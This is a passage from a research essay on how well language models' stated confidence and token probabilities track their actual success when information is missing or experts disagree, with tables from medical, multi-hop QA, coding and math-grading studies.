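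Li and colleagues tested this on emergency-department cases (MIMIC), medical licensing questions (MedQA) and questions that require combining three Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue). In MuSiQue they replaced missing paragraphs with related but useless ones, so the model couldn't infer from the text's length that information was missing. They estimated each true chance of success by having the model answer repeatedly. The table shows how well changes in confidence followed changes in success, and higher scores are better. The token probability is the probability the model assigns to answering now instead of seeking more information.

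| Model and measure | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, stated confidence | 0.247 | 0.374 | 0.412 |
| Kimi K2.6, token probability | 0.320 | 0.413 | 0.430 |
| Kimi K2.6, token probability after training | 0.474 | 0.467 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.222 | 0.355 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.353 | 0.413 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability after training | 0.447 | 0.489 | 0.717 |

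Stated confidence followed the evidence only loosely, and the untrained token probability followed it more closely in five of the six cases. Training on many versions of each problem improved the score every time, so the models could judge the evidence better than their stated confidence indicated. Size seems to matter little for stated confidence on MedQA, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.356, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter model, though the two are from different generations. In all three datasets, the missing evidence was an existing fact, not a choice left to the requester.

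On real coding tasks, the appropriate reduction in stated confidence can be very large. *SWE-Clar* (2026) had models build new software from incomplete client requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score was 75% with the complete requirements and 6% when it couldn't consult the client. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the scores were 71% and 5%. Neither model stated its confidence, but lowering it by 12 points, as GPT-5 did on the medical questions, would be far too little here. Stronger models may also need to lower their confidence more than weaker ones, as the earlier calculation suggested. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents with higher scores on complete queries generally lost more points when the queries were vague.

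In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that could ask for clarification still stated confidence above their success rates under all three methods tested, although their stated confidence was useful for ranking. People can be underconfident, as the developers who had to write out every constraint were in both phases of the study by Onagh and Nayebi.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) provides the best evidence on small models. Three small models read 1,200 conversations between students and a mathematics chatbot, made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had met a marking criterion, and stated the probability that each decision was right. Three human experts judged the same cases, and their majority view counted as correct. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 cases and split two to one on the other 213.

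A split decision resembles an open interface detail in that competent people read the same material differently. The confidence figures in the table are Burleigh's. The accuracy figures are estimates based on the published calibration errors, assuming that the models were overconfident at every confidence level on the split decisions. If the models weren't, accuracy fell by less than the table shows.

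| Model | Stated: unanimous, split | Estimated accuracy: unanimous, split | Fall in confidence as a share of the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.9%, 83.3% | 95%, 62% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.4%, 76.9% | 92%, 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.4%, 98.0% | 93%, 61% | 4% |

All three models lowered their confidence on the contested decisions, but by far too little. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for each, but Haiku reduced its confidence five times as much as Flash-Lite did. Small models differ enough here that knowing a model is small may not help predict how it will respond to ambiguity. Haiku was slightly underconfident over all 2,100 decisions, although it had badly overrated its hand-written networks in the sealed predictions.

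Burleigh warns that the models may not have recognized the ambiguity that divided the experts. Longer conversations, for instance, could both take experts more time and lower a model's confidence. Among the split decisions, confidence hardly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 for Haiku, 0.60 for nano and 0.51 for Flash-Lite.

The study also included three large models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, but Burleigh asked them only for decisions, not for confidence. Asking them the same confidence question, with the same reasoning settings for every model, would show whether Opus lowers its stated confidence more than Haiku does when experts disagree. This would still test contested judgments, not code with unstated requirements.
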